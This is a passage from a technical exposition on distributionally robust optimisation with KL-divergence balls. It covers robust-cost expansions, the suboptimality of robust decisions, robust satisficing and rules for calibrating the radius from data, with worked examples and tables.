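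| Radius | Optimal λ | Exact robust cost | Expansion, √ρ term only | Expansion, both terms | Pinsker bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.97 | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 2.37 | 0.145 | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.171 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.261 | 0.324 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.689 | 0.524 | 0.791 | 0.807 |
| 2.30 | 0.09 | 1.000 | 0.743 | 1.357 | 1.172 |

The two-term expansion agrees with the exact value to three decimals for radii up to 0.01. Its error is 0.0040 at radius 0.1, 0.00014 at 0.01 and 0.000005 at 0.001. Each tenfold cut in the radius divides the error by about thirty, as expected from a remainder of order ρ^(3/2). The √ρ term alone is always too low here because B's cost has a long upper tail.

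At radius 0.01, the variance-based bound gives 0.149, much closer to the true worst-case cost than Pinsker's 0.171. Pinsker's bound is tighter above a radius of about 0.18.

### Where the expansion fails

At radius 2.30 the expansion gives B a robust cost of 1.357, although B can never cost more than 1. This radius is just below B's saturation radius, but the expansion keeps growing beyond that point. It first exceeds 1 at a radius of about 1.46. Beyond that radius, a decision maker who used the expansion in place of the robust cost would prefer a certain loss of 1 to a 10% chance of losing 1. Pinsker's bound also exceeds 1 at larger radii, but it remains a valid upper bound, and one can always cap it at M.

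Skewness causes trouble at much smaller radii. The skewness term divided by the √ρ term is

(κ₃/s³)·√(2ρ)/6,

and the expansion is reliable only if this ratio is well below one. The quantity κ₃/s³ is the usual measure of skewness, and for option B it is 2.7. Suppose a different option costs 1,000 with probability 0.0001 and nothing otherwise. Its mean is 0.1, the same as B's, but its skewness is about 100. At radius 0.01 its exact robust cost is 3.76. The √ρ term alone gives 1.51, and both terms together give 4.85. At radius 0.0001 the expansion works again, giving 0.275 against an exact value of 0.272. How small a radius counts as small therefore depends on the cost, and for a rare, large loss it has to be comparable with the probability of the loss or smaller. At a fixed radius, as the probability p of an event shrinks, its worst-case probability falls only like ρ/log(1/p), a rate that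 no fixed number of terms in the expansion reproduces.

Lam's theorem assumes that the cost is not constant and that E_P[exp(βc)] is finite for all β close enough to zero. The first condition excludes a nominal model in which the decision carries no risk, such as P̂ after ten records of B without a loss. The second excludes heavy-tailed distributions. Wu, Leung and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* that these include the lognormal and Student t, both common models of financial returns. The robust cost is infinite when the cost has such an upper tail, so a finite value from the expansion does not approximate it.

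The condition on tails becomes much weaker when the ball surrounds P̂ and its radius shrinks with the sample size. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, prove that for a KL ball of radius a/n around the empirical distribution,

robust cost = sample mean + √(2a/n)·(sample standard deviation) + an error that shrinks faster than 1/√n.

For a single decision, the expansion of the worst-case cost needs only a finite variance. The largest of n independent costs with finite variance grows more slowly than √n. The adversary changes the weight of each record by a relative amount of order (c − m)/√n, where c is the record's cost and m is the mean, so even the largest change goes to zero and the quadratic approximation to the divergence holds for every record at once. Blanchet and Shapiro warn that the expansion may fail if the radius shrinks too slowly and the cost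 has an infinite moment of some order above two.

Choosing among decisions also requires the error to be small for all of them at once. Duchi and colleagues prove this when the set of decisions is closed and bounded and the cost changes by at most a factor times the change in the decision, where the square of that factor has a finite mean. Blanchet and Shapiro prove it for all distributions on a bounded interval whose variance stays above a positive floor. The floor matters because a cost with a small variance and a fixed range can be extremely skewed, like the loss of 1,000 above.

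### Robustness as a penalty on variability

When the expansion is accurate, minimising the robust cost is nearly the same as minimising

m + √(2ρ)·s,

with m and s computed for each decision under the nominal model. The radius then acts as a price on standard deviation. A ball of radius 0.005 charges 0.1 per unit of standard deviation, and a ball of radius 0.02 charges 0.2. Wu and colleagues read the radius in this way for investors, as a measure of how strongly they dislike deviations from the expected return. For a normally distributed return the formula is exact, as the closed form in the previous section shows. If such a return has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 20%, a radius of 0.031 is enough to bring its worst-case mean down to zero.

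Fixing λ instead of ρ gives a penalty on the variance, because λ log E_P[exp(c/λ)] is approximately m + s²/(2λ) by the series at the start of this section. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) develops this approximation for smooth divergences in general and finds that skewness and higher moments matter less than the mean and variance when the robustness parameter is small. It therefore recommends choosing that parameter by estimating the mean and variance of the out-of-sample reward.

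The mean–variance approximation helps explain what a KL ball does, but the exact robust cost can be easier to minimise. Kuhn and colleagues observe that when the cost is convex in the decision, the robust problem is also convex, but the mean–variance problem can still be computationally intractable.

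## What the robust decision costs when the estimate is right

Suppose the nominal model P is exactly right. Let m(x) be the expected cost of decision x under P, let x₀ be the decision that minimises it, and let x_ρ be the robust decision at radius ρ. The suboptimality of the robust decision is then m(x_ρ) − m(x₀). How fast it grows with ρ depends on whether the decision can change gradually or has to jump between separate options.

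### A bound in three steps

Let R_ρ(x) be the robust cost of x at radius ρ, and suppose that costs lie between 0 and M. Then

m(x_ρ) ≤ R_ρ(x_ρ) ≤ R_ρ(x₀) ≤ m(x₀) + M√(ρ/2).

The first inequality holds because P lies in the ball, and the second because x_ρ minimises the robust cost. The third is Pinsker's bound, applied to x₀. Subtracting m(x₀) from both ends shows that the expected cost of x_ρ exceeds that of x₀ by at most M√(ρ/2) at every radius. For small radii, the expansion of the robust cost gives a tighter bound, s(x₀)√(2ρ) plus terms of order ρ, where s(x₀) is the standard deviation of the best decision's cost.

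The argument makes no assumptions about the set of decisions, which may be finite, discrete or non-convex. The decision maker can compute the limit before solving the robust problem, since it involves only x₀. The argument also holds when a Bayesian averages over several nominal models. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2023), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, put a KL ball around each model in a parametric family and average the worst cases over the posterior. To first order, their objective is the posterior average of mean + √(2ρ)·(standard deviation), so the limit becomes √(2ρ) times the posterior average of the standard deviation.

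The first inequality gives something away, because the robust decision has a worst case of its own. Keeping that term gives

m(x_ρ) − m(x₀) ≤ [R_ρ(x₀) − m(x₀)] − [R_ρ(x_ρ) − m(x_ρ)] ≈ √(2ρ)·(s(x₀) − s(x_ρ)).

The robust decision never raises expected cost by more than it reduces exposure to the worst case. At radius 0.005, it adds at most about 0.1 to expected cost for each unit of standard deviation it removes. If s(x_ρ) approaches s(x₀) as the ball shrinks, the increase in expected cost falls faster than √ρ.

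### When the decision can shift gradually

Take a single decision variable x, such as an order quantity, and suppose x₀ is not at the edge of the allowed range. Then m has slope zero at x₀. Let h be its curvature there, which we assume is positive, and let s′ be the slope of the standard deviation. For a small ball the robust decision approximately minimises m(x) + √(2ρ)s(x). Setting the derivative to zero gives h(x − x₀) + √(2ρ)s′ = 0, so

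x_ρ − x₀ ≈ −√(2ρ)·s′/h.

The decision moves by order √ρ. Since m is flat at x₀, the expected cost rises only with the square of the move, by h(x_ρ − x₀)²/2 = ρs′²/h. The standard deviation is not flat there, so it falls in proportion to the move, by √(2ρ)s′²/h. Each unit of standard deviation removed therefore raises the expected cost by √(ρ/2), half the ceiling from the three-step argument.

A small forecasting problem shows the rates exactly. A forecaster states a probability x that option B will bring a loss, and the penalty is (1 − x)² if the loss happens and x² if it does not. Under the nominal model, the best forecast is 0.1, with an expected penalty of 0.09. For any forecast below one half, the penalty is larger if the loss happens, so the worst model in the ball is the one with the highest loss probability. If that probability is below one half, the robust forecast equals it.

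At radius 0.01 the robust forecast is 0.145. The expected cost rises from 0.0900 to 0.0920, or 2.2%, while the standard deviation falls from 0.240 to 0.213, or 11%. At radius 0.001 the forecast is 0.114, the expected cost rises by 0.0002 and the standard deviation falls by 0.008. Dividing the radius by ten divides the increase in expected cost by about eleven, but the reduction in standard deviation by only about three. The general limit on the increase in expected cost for this problem, 0.24√(2ρ), is 0.034 at radius 0.01, about seventeen times the actual increase.

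*Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* proves the result for several decision variables. Unlike the setting above, it fixes the penalty λ instead of the radius, works with rewards, and assumes that the reward is smooth and strictly concave and that no constraint binds at the optimum. The robust decision then shifts by order 1/λ, the expected reward falls by order 1/λ², and the variance of the reward falls by order 1/λ. For KL divergence, the theorem also implies that the loss in expected reward is about the reduction in variance divided by 4λ.

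These orders carry over to the ball because λ* is approximately s/√(2ρ) when the ball is small, so 1/λ corresponds to √ρ and 1/λ² to ρ. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, work directly with the ball and define a decision's sensitivity as the rate at which its worst-case cost grows as the radius increases from zero. For KL, this rate is √2 times the standard deviation of the cost, measured per unit of √ρ.

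The theorem in the calibration paper also covers decisions computed from n records. The finite sample adds a term of order 1/(λn) to the expected reward, which can be positive or negative, so a robust decision can sometimes beat the ordinary one out of sample. If the decision is computed from the true distribution instead of the sample, this term disappears and only the loss from robustness remains.

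### When the options nearly tie

The two options in the running example leave no room for gradual movement. A's robust cost is always 0.15, and B's, which is its worst-case loss probability, reaches 0.15 when

ρ = 0.15 log(0.15/0.1) + 0.85 log(0.85/0.9) ≈ 0.0122.

Below this radius the robust decision is B, and its suboptimality is zero if the estimate is right. Above it the robust decision is A, and its suboptimality is 0.05 however large the ball becomes. Suboptimality therefore jumps at this radius instead of rising gradually.

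Even if the decision maker could insure any fraction of the risk at the same rate, the best choice would still be all or nothing, with the switch at the same radius, because both the nominal and the robust cost would be linear in that fraction. The smooth result fails because the nominal optimum, no insurance, is at the edge of the range, where the expected cost has a nonzero slope.

At the switching radius the three-step bound is as tight as it can be. A's robust cost equals its expected cost, and the robust costs of A and B are equal, so the first two inequalities hold with equality. Changing the price of A moves the switch:

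| Price of A | Switching radius | Cost of robustness just above it | First-order bound, s√(2ρ) | Pinsker bound, M√(ρ/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.0005 | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 0.016 |
| 0.12 | 0.0021 | 0.020 | 0.0195 | 0.032 |
| 0.15 | 0.0122 | 0.050 | 0.0469 | 0.078 |
| 0.20 | 0.0444 | 0.100 | 0.0894 | 0.149 |

For any small radius, we can therefore set A's price so that the robust decision's suboptimality is almost exactly s√(2ρ), so no bound that depends only on the radius and the standard deviation can have a better rate than √ρ. The first-order bound is slightly below the true suboptimality because it omits the skewness term. Pinsker's constant cannot be improved either. If B's loss probability were 0.5 and A cost 0.51, the robust decision would switch from B to A at a radius of 0.0002, where M√(ρ/2) is 0.01, the same as the suboptimality.

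This argument fixes the radius first and then finds a problem that is bad for it. If we instead fix a problem with finitely many options and then shrink the ball, the robust decision's suboptimality is exactly zero once the radius is small enough, though a near tie between options means the radius must be smaller. A theorem that must hold for all problems can therefore have a √ρ bound even though suboptimality shrinks much faster in any particular one.

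The cost of robustness can also fall as the radius rises. This happens if A is replaced by an option C that costs 2 with probability 0.0001 and 0.15 otherwise. At radius 0.0444, C's robust cost is 0.172 and B's is 0.2, so the robust decision is C and the cost of robustness is 0.05. At radius 5, B's robust cost has reached its maximum of 1, while C's is about 1.29. The robust decision is B again, and the cost of robustness returns to zero. The cost of robustness cannot fall this way while the mean-plus-standard-deviation approximation holds, because a larger weight on standard deviation can only move the choice towards a lower spread and a higher mean.

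### Experiments on the trade-off

The calibration paper tests its theory on inventory, portfolio and medical data. In the inventory simulation, each unit costs 2 and sells for 30. Seventy per cent of the time, demand comes from an exponential distribution with mean 10, and otherwise from one with mean 100. The paper solves the robust problem around this true distribution and plots the mean reward against its variance for each λ. The curve shows how much mean reward robustness gives up to reduce variance when there is no sampling error. The paper then plots the same curve for decisions computed from 10, 30 and 50 records. These curves fall short of the first by a gap that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records.

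The portfolio test divides money among ten industry stock indices using 50 months of returns, from April 1968 to June 1972. The true distribution of returns is unknown, so the test uses the bootstrap. It draws artificial data sets from the real one with replacement, solves the robust problem on each, and evaluates the resulting decisions on the original data. At λ = 1/3, the estimated variance of the investor's utility was 42% lower than without robustness, while the expected utility was only 0.07% lower.

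The second percentage understates the loss from robustness. The utility function is −exp(−return), which is close to −1 for any ordinary monthly return, so any change looks tiny as a percentage. A loss of 0.07% is worth about 0.07 percentage points of return a month, or just over 0.8 points a year. An investor might well accept that for a 42% fall in variance, but it is not negligible. On three later periods of 50 months each, more robust portfolios again had lower mean utility and lower variance.

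In the third test, a logistic regression on 569 breast cancer records, λ = 5 cut the variance of the log-likelihood by 33% and raised its mean by 1.1%. At λ = 2.5 the mean was about the same as without robustness and the variance was nearly 40% lower. Robustness cannot raise the mean when the nominal model is exactly right, but it can here because the bootstrap also measures the effect of estimating from a finite sample.

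Robustness was much more expensive in the inventory problem that Gotoh and colleagues studied in 2025. Each unit costs 2 and sells for 10, leftovers are worthless, and each unit of unmet demand costs another 4. The nominal model is a sample of 100 demands, mostly from a distribution with mean 10 and occasionally from one with mean 100. Gotoh and colleagues use a chi-squared divergence that agrees with KL for small reweightings, and report that a KL ball generates the same set of decisions in this problem.

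| Radius | Expected profit | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 211 |
| 0.114 | 10.3 | 190 |
| 1.7 | 3.3 | 186 |

The first step gives up 22% of the expected profit for a 10% fall in sensitivity. The second gives up another 7.0 of profit and reduces sensitivity by only 4. By then the order has risen from 24 units to 44, because the worst cases in this problem occur when demand is high and the seller has run out.

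The 22% loss is consistent with the smooth theory. For this divergence, the robust decision can give up at most √0.114 times the fall in sensitivity, or 7.1 in profit. The smooth theory predicts about half of that, 3.5, and the actual loss was 2.9. The percentage is large because the expected profit is small compared with the spread. The phrase "an order of magnitude smaller" describes how the two effects shrink with the radius, so it is a poor guide to their relative sizes at a radius someone would use.

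A large loss in expected profit from robustness can also be a reason to change the problem. Gotoh and colleagues add an option to return unsold items to the supplier for 0.75 each, and charge the seller the option's expected value up front. At an order of 44 units, the expected profit stays at 3.3 and the sensitivity falls from 186 to 178, because the refunds offset part of the loss on unsold stock when demand is low. A real supplier would probably charge more than the expected value, and the example leaves out that extra cost. It still shows that the loss from robustness depends on the available decisions as well as the radius.

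### Naming an acceptable cost instead of a radius

Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, object that the radius is hard to interpret and that theoretical confidence bounds are usually too loose to set it. Cross-validation can help, but it needs more data than many decision makers have. Long, Sim and Zhou propose that the decision maker instead choose a target cost τ, somewhat above the lowest nominal cost. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011) makes a similar philosophical argument, that when probabilities have no clear meaning, a rational person should maximise the robustness of a satisfactory outcome rather than expected utility.

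With KL divergence, the method looks for the decision with the smallest λ such that

E_Q[c] ≤ τ + λ KL(Q‖P) for every Q that P allows.

The expected cost may exceed the target under models other than P, but only in proportion to how far they are from P. Long and colleagues call the smallest λ the fragility of the decision. Moving the divergence to the left-hand side and applying the Gibbs formula turns the condition into

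λ log E_P[exp(c/λ)] ≤ τ,

which is the form that Yan, Zhou and Guo (2024), in *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model*, derive. The left-hand side is the penalised cost from earlier sections, so the method amounts to choosing the penalty through a budget.

In the running example, suppose the decision maker sets a target expected cost of 0.12, which is 20% above B's 0.10. Option A costs 0.15, so it misses the target even under P. For B, the smallest λ is about 2.50. In the second city, where the loss probability is 0.2 and the divergence is 0.0444, B's expected cost is guaranteed to be at most 0.12 + 2.50 × 0.0444 = 0.231, and it is actually 0.2. If the target is 0.15 or more, A meets it under every model with λ = 0, so the method selects A.

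Setting Q = P in the condition shows that the chosen decision has a nominal cost of at most τ. Robustness therefore raises the nominal cost by at most τ minus its lowest possible value. The decision maker limits this increase in advance by choosing τ, and the optimisation determines how much protection is possible within that limit. With a ball, they choose the radius first, and the increase depends on that choice.

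The calibration paper describes an older satisficing rule that finds the largest ball in which some decision still meets the target. With a target of 0.12, this rule also selects B, with a radius of 0.0021. It gives no guarantee outside that ball, whereas the newer rule limits the excess over the target at every distance. Yan and colleagues also show that, under the nominal model, the probability that the cost of a single outcome exceeds τ by more than α is at most exp(−α/λ). For B with a target of 0.12, this bounds the probability of a loss at about 0.70, while the true probability is 0.1, so the guarantee is weak unless λ is small compared with the costs.

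For KL balls and costs that are convex in the decision, setting a target leads to the same decisions as setting a radius. The lowest penalised cost is then a convex function of λ, so every λ that a target can select is also optimal for some radius. In a portfolio simulation with ten stocks and 30 observations, Long and colleagues report that satisficing gave a better combination of average return and average loss in the worst 5% of cases than the ball did. Its results also changed smoothly with the target, while those of the ball sometimes jumped with the radius. But the simulation used Wasserstein distance and a separate fragility for the constraint on losses, so the comparison does not carry over to a single KL ball. Long and colleagues prefer Wasserstein partly because KL satisficing, like the KL ball, gives no guarantee against outcomes missing from the sample.

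A target is easier to discuss than a radius, particularly when it is stated as a percentage over the nominal optimum, but it doesn't reflect which models are plausible. A decision maker with a target of 0.14 keeps B even if they have good reason to expect a loss probability of 0.2, while one with a target of 0.15 buys A even if the loss probability is at most 0.12 in every plausible model. Long and colleagues concede that a target can also be hard to specify, and argue only that it is more tangible than a radius.

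## Choosing the radius from the amount of data

If the data and the future outcomes come from the same distribution P, the ball only has to protect against sampling error. More data then justify a smaller ball, but published rules differ widely on how small. With ten possible outcomes, 1,000 records and 95% confidence, one standard rule gives a radius almost forty times as large as another. Most of the gap arises because some rules are designed to make the ball contain P, while others only make the robust cost an upper bound on the true expected cost.

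### Making the ball contain the true distribution

Let ξ have K possible outcomes. A sample of n records can produce only finitely many empirical distributions, which information theorists call types. There are at most (n+1)^K of them, because each outcome's count lies between 0 and n. The probability that the records produce a particular type t is at most exp(−n KL(t‖P)). Adding up over all types whose divergence from P exceeds r gives

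Pr(KL(P̂‖P) > r) ≤ (n+1)^K e^(−nr).

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability β and solving for r gives the radius

ρ = (K log(n+1) + log(1/β))/n.

For K = 10, n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, this radius is 0.072. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2021), in *A General Framework for Learning-Based Distributionally Robust MPC of Markov Jump Systems*, use almost the same radius to control a system that switches at random between modes with unknown probabilities. They value it because it is valid at every sample size. They also let β fall over time, for example in proportion to 1/t². The failure probabilities then have a finite sum, so the ball misses the true distribution only finitely often, and the radius still shrinks to zero. Counting the types exactly, which they mention as a slight improvement, lowers the radius in the example to 0.052.

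The method of types is still very conservative. With two outcomes and ten records, as for option B in the running example, it gives a radius of 0.78. If B's true loss probability is 0.1, the ball excludes the true distribution only when the records contain seven or more losses. This happens in about one in 110,000 samples, although the decision maker allowed one in twenty.

A less cautious rule uses a limit theorem. As n grows with K fixed, 2n·KL(P̂‖P) approaches a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, one for each probability that can vary freely. For K = 10 the 95% point is 16.9, and dividing by 2n gives a radius of 0.0085. The 95% coverage is guaranteed only in the limit, so this radius can be unreliable when many outcomes are rare.

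When P is known and the problem is small, exact coverage can be computed as a finite sum over types, the possible values of P̂. For option B with ten records, the chi-square radius is 0.192 and gives 98.7% coverage. The smallest radius with at least 95% coverage is 0.154, which also gives 98.7% because P̂ can take only a few values. With ten outcomes and 1,000 records there are about 3 × 10²¹ types, too many to enumerate. The exact radius also depends on the unknown P, so this calculation is better suited to checking a rule than to replacing it.

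*An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) gives an exact formula for the probability that the ball fails to cover P. At every n,

−log Pr(failure) = n·KL(ω‖P) + D,

where ω is the distribution of a typical record in the samples that fail, and D measures how strongly the records in such a sample depend on one another. If P is uniform, ω equals P and the whole exponent is D. For P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), at the smallest radius with 95% coverage, D makes up at least 88% of the exponent, and its share rises towards one as n grows. The failing samples therefore do not lean in any common direction. A few have too many of one outcome, a few have too many of another, and on average they look like P. Compare the samples that underestimate one particular cost by more than 1.645 standard errors, which also make up about 5% of all samples. They do lean in a common direction,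 towards cheap outcomes, and the share of D tends to about 29%. A ball that covers P has to allow for errors in every direction, although only errors in the direction of the cost can hurt the decision maker.

### Guaranteeing the cost without covering the distribution

For a small ball around P̂, the robust cost of a fixed decision is approximately the sample mean plus √(2ρ) times the sample standard deviation. Choosing ρ = z²/(2n) turns this into

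sample mean + z·(standard deviation)/√n,

which is the textbook upper confidence limit for a mean. With z = 1.96 the radius is 1.92/n, or 0.0019 for 1,000 records, whatever the number of outcomes. The square of 1.96 is 3.84, the 95% point of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The true expected cost lies between the lowest and highest expected costs over the ball about 95% of the time, and below the highest about 97.5% of the time. A decision maker who wants only the upper guarantee, at 95%, can use 1.35/n.

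This radius is based on Art Owen's empirical likelihood, which builds confidence intervals by reweighting the observed data. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong showed that one degree of freedom is also enough for the optimal value of a whole decision problem when the best decision is unique. In large samples the computed decision is close to the best one, so only the uncertainty about the best decision's cost matters.

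| Rule (K = 10, n = 1,000, 95%) | Radius | Margin over the sample mean, in standard deviations | The same margin in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of types | 0.072 | 0.38 | 12.0 |
| Method of types, exact count | 0.052 | 0.32 | 10.2 |
| Chi-square, 9 degrees of freedom | 0.0085 | 0.13 | 4.1 |
| Empirical likelihood, 1 degree of freedom | 0.0019 | 0.062 | 1.96 |

The smallest ball in the table contains P only about 8% of the time. Its guarantee still holds because the worst distribution in the ball differs from the centre only in the direction that raises the cost, and it usually lies further in that direction than P does.

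The radius must be larger if the guarantee has to hold for many decisions at once. If the decisions are all possible portfolios of three stocks, including short positions, the square of the largest standardised error over all the portfolios follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the radius rises to 0.0039. If the decisions can produce every pattern of costs over the ten outcomes, there are nine degrees of freedom and the radius equals the covering radius. Covering P is therefore appropriate when the guarantee must hold for every possible cost function, but the resulting radius is larger than necessary for a particular problem. Lam (2019), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treats the intermediate case. According to *From Data to Decisions*, he requires the estimated cost to lie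 above the true cost for all decisions simultaneously with a prescribed probability, and shows that suitably scaled KL balls achieve this in the limit.

### The two directions of KL

The covering results above bound KL(P̂‖P), so they give a radius ρ for the ball of all Q with KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ ρ. The KL ball used so far instead contains all Q with KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ ρ. When every outcome appears often in the data, the two divergences are nearly equal, and so are the radii for the two balls. With few data, the divergences behave very differently.

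If ten records of option B show no loss and the radius is 0.192, the KL(Q‖P̂) ball contains only P̂, so B's robust cost is 0. For a model Q with loss probability q, KL(P̂‖Q) = log(1/(1−q)), so the KL(P̂‖Q) ball contains every loss probability up to 1 − e^(−0.192) = 0.175. With this ball, the decision maker prefers A, which costs 0.15. With one loss in ten records, the worst-case loss probabilities are 0.327 for KL(Q‖P̂) and 0.372 for KL(P̂‖Q).

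The ball in KL(P̂‖Q) also reduces to a search over one number. Let M be the highest cost over all outcomes that the decision maker considers possible, seen or unseen. For any α above M, Jensen's inequality gives

log E_Q[α − c] ≥ E_P̂[log(α − c)] − KL(P̂‖Q).

Rearranging shows that no Q in the ball has an expected cost above

α − e^(−ρ)·exp(E_P̂[log(α − c)]),

and the lowest value of this expression over α ≥ M is the robust cost. The formula makes the price of including unseen outcomes visible. However many records there are, the adversary can move a probability of up to 1 − e^(−ρ) onto an outcome that never occurred, so the robust cost depends on how bad the decision maker thinks such an outcome could be. At the method-of-types radius of 0.072 this probability is 6.9%. At the empirical-likelihood radius it is 0.2%.

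*From Data to Decisions* gives a reason to prefer this direction. For problems with finitely many outcomes, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn look for the lowest cost estimate that can be computed from data while meeting one requirement. The probability that the true cost exceeds the estimate must fall at least as fast as e^(−rn), whatever the true distribution. The unique solution is the robust cost over the ball KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ r.

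The argument uses Sanov's theorem, by which data resembling P̂ occur with probability roughly exp(−n KL(P̂‖Q)) if Q is the true distribution. Suppose another method gave an estimate below the robust cost for a particular P̂. Then some Q with KL(P̂‖Q) below r would have an expected cost above that estimate. If Q were the true distribution, data like P̂ would occur with a probability that falls more slowly than e^(−rn), and the estimate would be too low each time, which violates the requirement.

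In this theorem the radius r is the rate at which the failure probability must decay. It stays fixed as n grows, so the ball does not shrink and the margin over the sample mean stays at about √(2r) standard deviations. This suits a decision maker who wants the failure probability to fall exponentially with n. Someone content with a 5% failure probability at every sample size needs a radius of order 1/n, which the theorem does not cover.

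### Outcomes missing from the data

When outcomes are continuous, no ball of finite radius around P̂ contains P, because each record has probability zero under P and the divergence between P̂ and P is therefore infinite in either direction. The one-degree-of-freedom rule still applies because it concerns the mean of a cost and requires only that the cost have finite variance.

Bootstrap calibration has a similar difficulty. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026), a paper on planning for rare extreme events, draws artificial samples from the empirical distribution and measures each one's distance from it as a weighted sum of KL divergence and Wasserstein distance. The radius is the quantile of these distances at the chosen confidence level. With KL alone and n distinct records, the radius would be about 0.57 however large n is, because each artificial sample leaves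 out more than a third of the records and repeats others.

Even the guarantee on cost can fail when outcomes are continuous and the set of decisions is rich. Liu, Van Parys and Lam prove this in *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* with a counterexample whose cost is continuous in both the decision and the outcome. They use a generalisation of the fact that the sines of the whole numbers come arbitrarily close to every value between −1 and 1. Roughly, a family of cost functions that oscillate faster and faster contains one that is low at every observed record, although its true average is not low.

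Liu, Van Parys and Lam smooth the divergence by replacing KL(P̂‖Q) with the smallest KL(P′‖Q) over all distributions P′ within a small Wasserstein or Lévy–Prokhorov distance of P̂. Both distances allow each record to move slightly, so P′ can spread the records out and a continuous Q is no longer infinitely far away. For any positive amount of smoothing, and with very weak assumptions on the cost, the resulting robust cost bounds the true cost for all decisions at once, at the required exponential rate. They also show that it is nearly the lowest estimate with this property, and that it is no harder to compute than standard robust problems based on divergences or on Wasserstein distance. The decision maker must choose a second parameter, the amount of smoothing.

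Another remedy is to centre the ball on a fitted parametric model, which gives positive probability to outcomes absent from the data. The problem can return in computation, because one usually replaces the model with a finite number of random draws. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) points out that a KL ball around m equally likely draws stops growing once its radius reaches log m, which is 7.6 for 2,000 draws.

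### Heavy-tailed rewards

An outlier in the data causes the opposite problem to a missing outcome. Van Parys and Zwart (2025), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, consider a nonnegative reward that can be very large, with Pr(reward > u) falling only like a power of u. The decision maker wants an estimate that rarely exceeds the true mean. Subtracting a fixed margin Δ from the sample mean does not achieve this reliably, because a single reward above nΔ is enough to push the estimate too high. For any fixed Δ, the probability of this happening falls like a power of n, not exponentially. A robust estimate based on the 1-Wasserstein distance fails for the same reason, since it is never more than the radius below the sample mean.

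The KL ball handles outliers well because removing one of n records from P̂ requires a divergence KL(Q‖P̂) of only log(n/(n−1)), or about 1/n, however large the record is. Suppose 999 rewards equal 1 and one equals 5,000, so the sample mean is 6.0. At the radius 1.92/n the adversary can discard the outlier completely, and the robust estimate is 1. Subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the mean instead gives −3.8, which is impossible for a nonnegative reward.

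Van Parys and Zwart prove that if the radius ρ shrinks suitably, with nρ growing faster than log log n, the KL estimate exceeds the true mean with a probability of about e^(−nρ). The probability that it falls below the true mean by more than any fixed amount decreases exponentially, at the same rate as for the plain sample mean. The estimate is again the least conservative of its kind. Truncating large rewards can match this, but requires a known bound on a moment of the distribution. The result applies to costs that are bounded above, and so to non-negative rewards. Van Parys and Zwart note that arbitrarily high costs require a further assumption about the tail.

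### From the guarantee to the excess cost

A guarantee that the robust cost exceeds the true cost also limits how much the decision loses out of sample. Let x̂ be the decision that minimises the robust cost R̂ around P̂, let m̂ and ŝ be the sample mean and standard deviation of a decision's cost, and let m, s and x₀ be the true mean, the true standard deviation and the truly best decision, as before. If the guarantee holds at x̂, then

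m(x̂) ≤ R̂(x̂) ≤ R̂(x₀) ≈ m̂(x₀) + √(2ρ)·ŝ(x₀).

Subtracting m(x₀) from both ends gives

excess cost ≤ √(2ρ)·s(x₀) + [m̂(x₀) − m(x₀)], approximately.

The bracketed term is the sampling error in the cost of one fixed decision, and its size is about s(x₀)/√n. With ρ = a/n, the bound is therefore of order s(x₀)/√n. For 1,000 records and the one-degree-of-freedom radius, the first term is 0.062 standard deviations and one standard error is 0.032 standard deviations.

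The only cost spread in the suboptimality bound is that of the best decision. Other decisions, even those with highly variable costs, matter only through the requirement that the guarantee hold at the chosen decision x̂. If the best decision has no risk, the bound is zero. For example, if riskless option A is the right choice because B's true loss probability is 0.2, the suboptimality is zero as long as the guarantee holds at the option chosen.

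For smooth problems the bound is too pessimistic. A robust decision with ρ = a/n lies within order 1/√n of x₀, where the expected cost is flat, so the excess cost is of order 1/n.

### When the radius shrinks faster or slower than 1/n

Blanchet and Shapiro work out what happens to the robust decision in large samples. For KL everything depends on nρ, the radius multiplied by the number of records. Take a single decision variable whose best value is not at the edge of its range. Let h be the curvature of the expected cost at x₀, s′ the slope of the standard deviation there, and τ² the variance of the slope of the cost c(x, ξ) at x₀. Their theorem then says that, if nρ approaches a constant a,

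x̂ − x₀ ≈ −(Z + √(2a)·s′)/(h√n),

where Z is a normal variable with mean zero and variance τ². The term in Z is ordinary sampling error, and the other term is a constant shift caused by the ball. Squaring, averaging and multiplying by h/2 gives the average excess cost.

| Radius | Robust decision | Average excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| nρ → 0 | same as the sample average decision, to first order | τ²/(2hn) |
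| nρ → a | shifted by about as much as the sampling error | τ²/(2hn) + a·s′²/(hn) |
| nρ → ∞, ρ → 0 | the shift exceeds the sampling error | about ρ·s′²/h |

The extra term in the middle row is the cost of robustness from the previous section, ρs′²/h, with ρ = a/n. In large samples it adds to the excess cost of the ordinary method.

In the forecasting problem of the previous section, where the forecaster states B's loss probability, the sample average forecast has an average excess cost of 0.09/n. A ball of radius 1.92/n adds about 0.35/n, making the total nearly five times as large. With 1,000 records, the method-of-types radius adds about 0.003, more than thirty times the excess cost from sampling error alone. These amounts are all small next to the expected penalty of 0.09, but both radii increase the average excess cost instead of reducing it.

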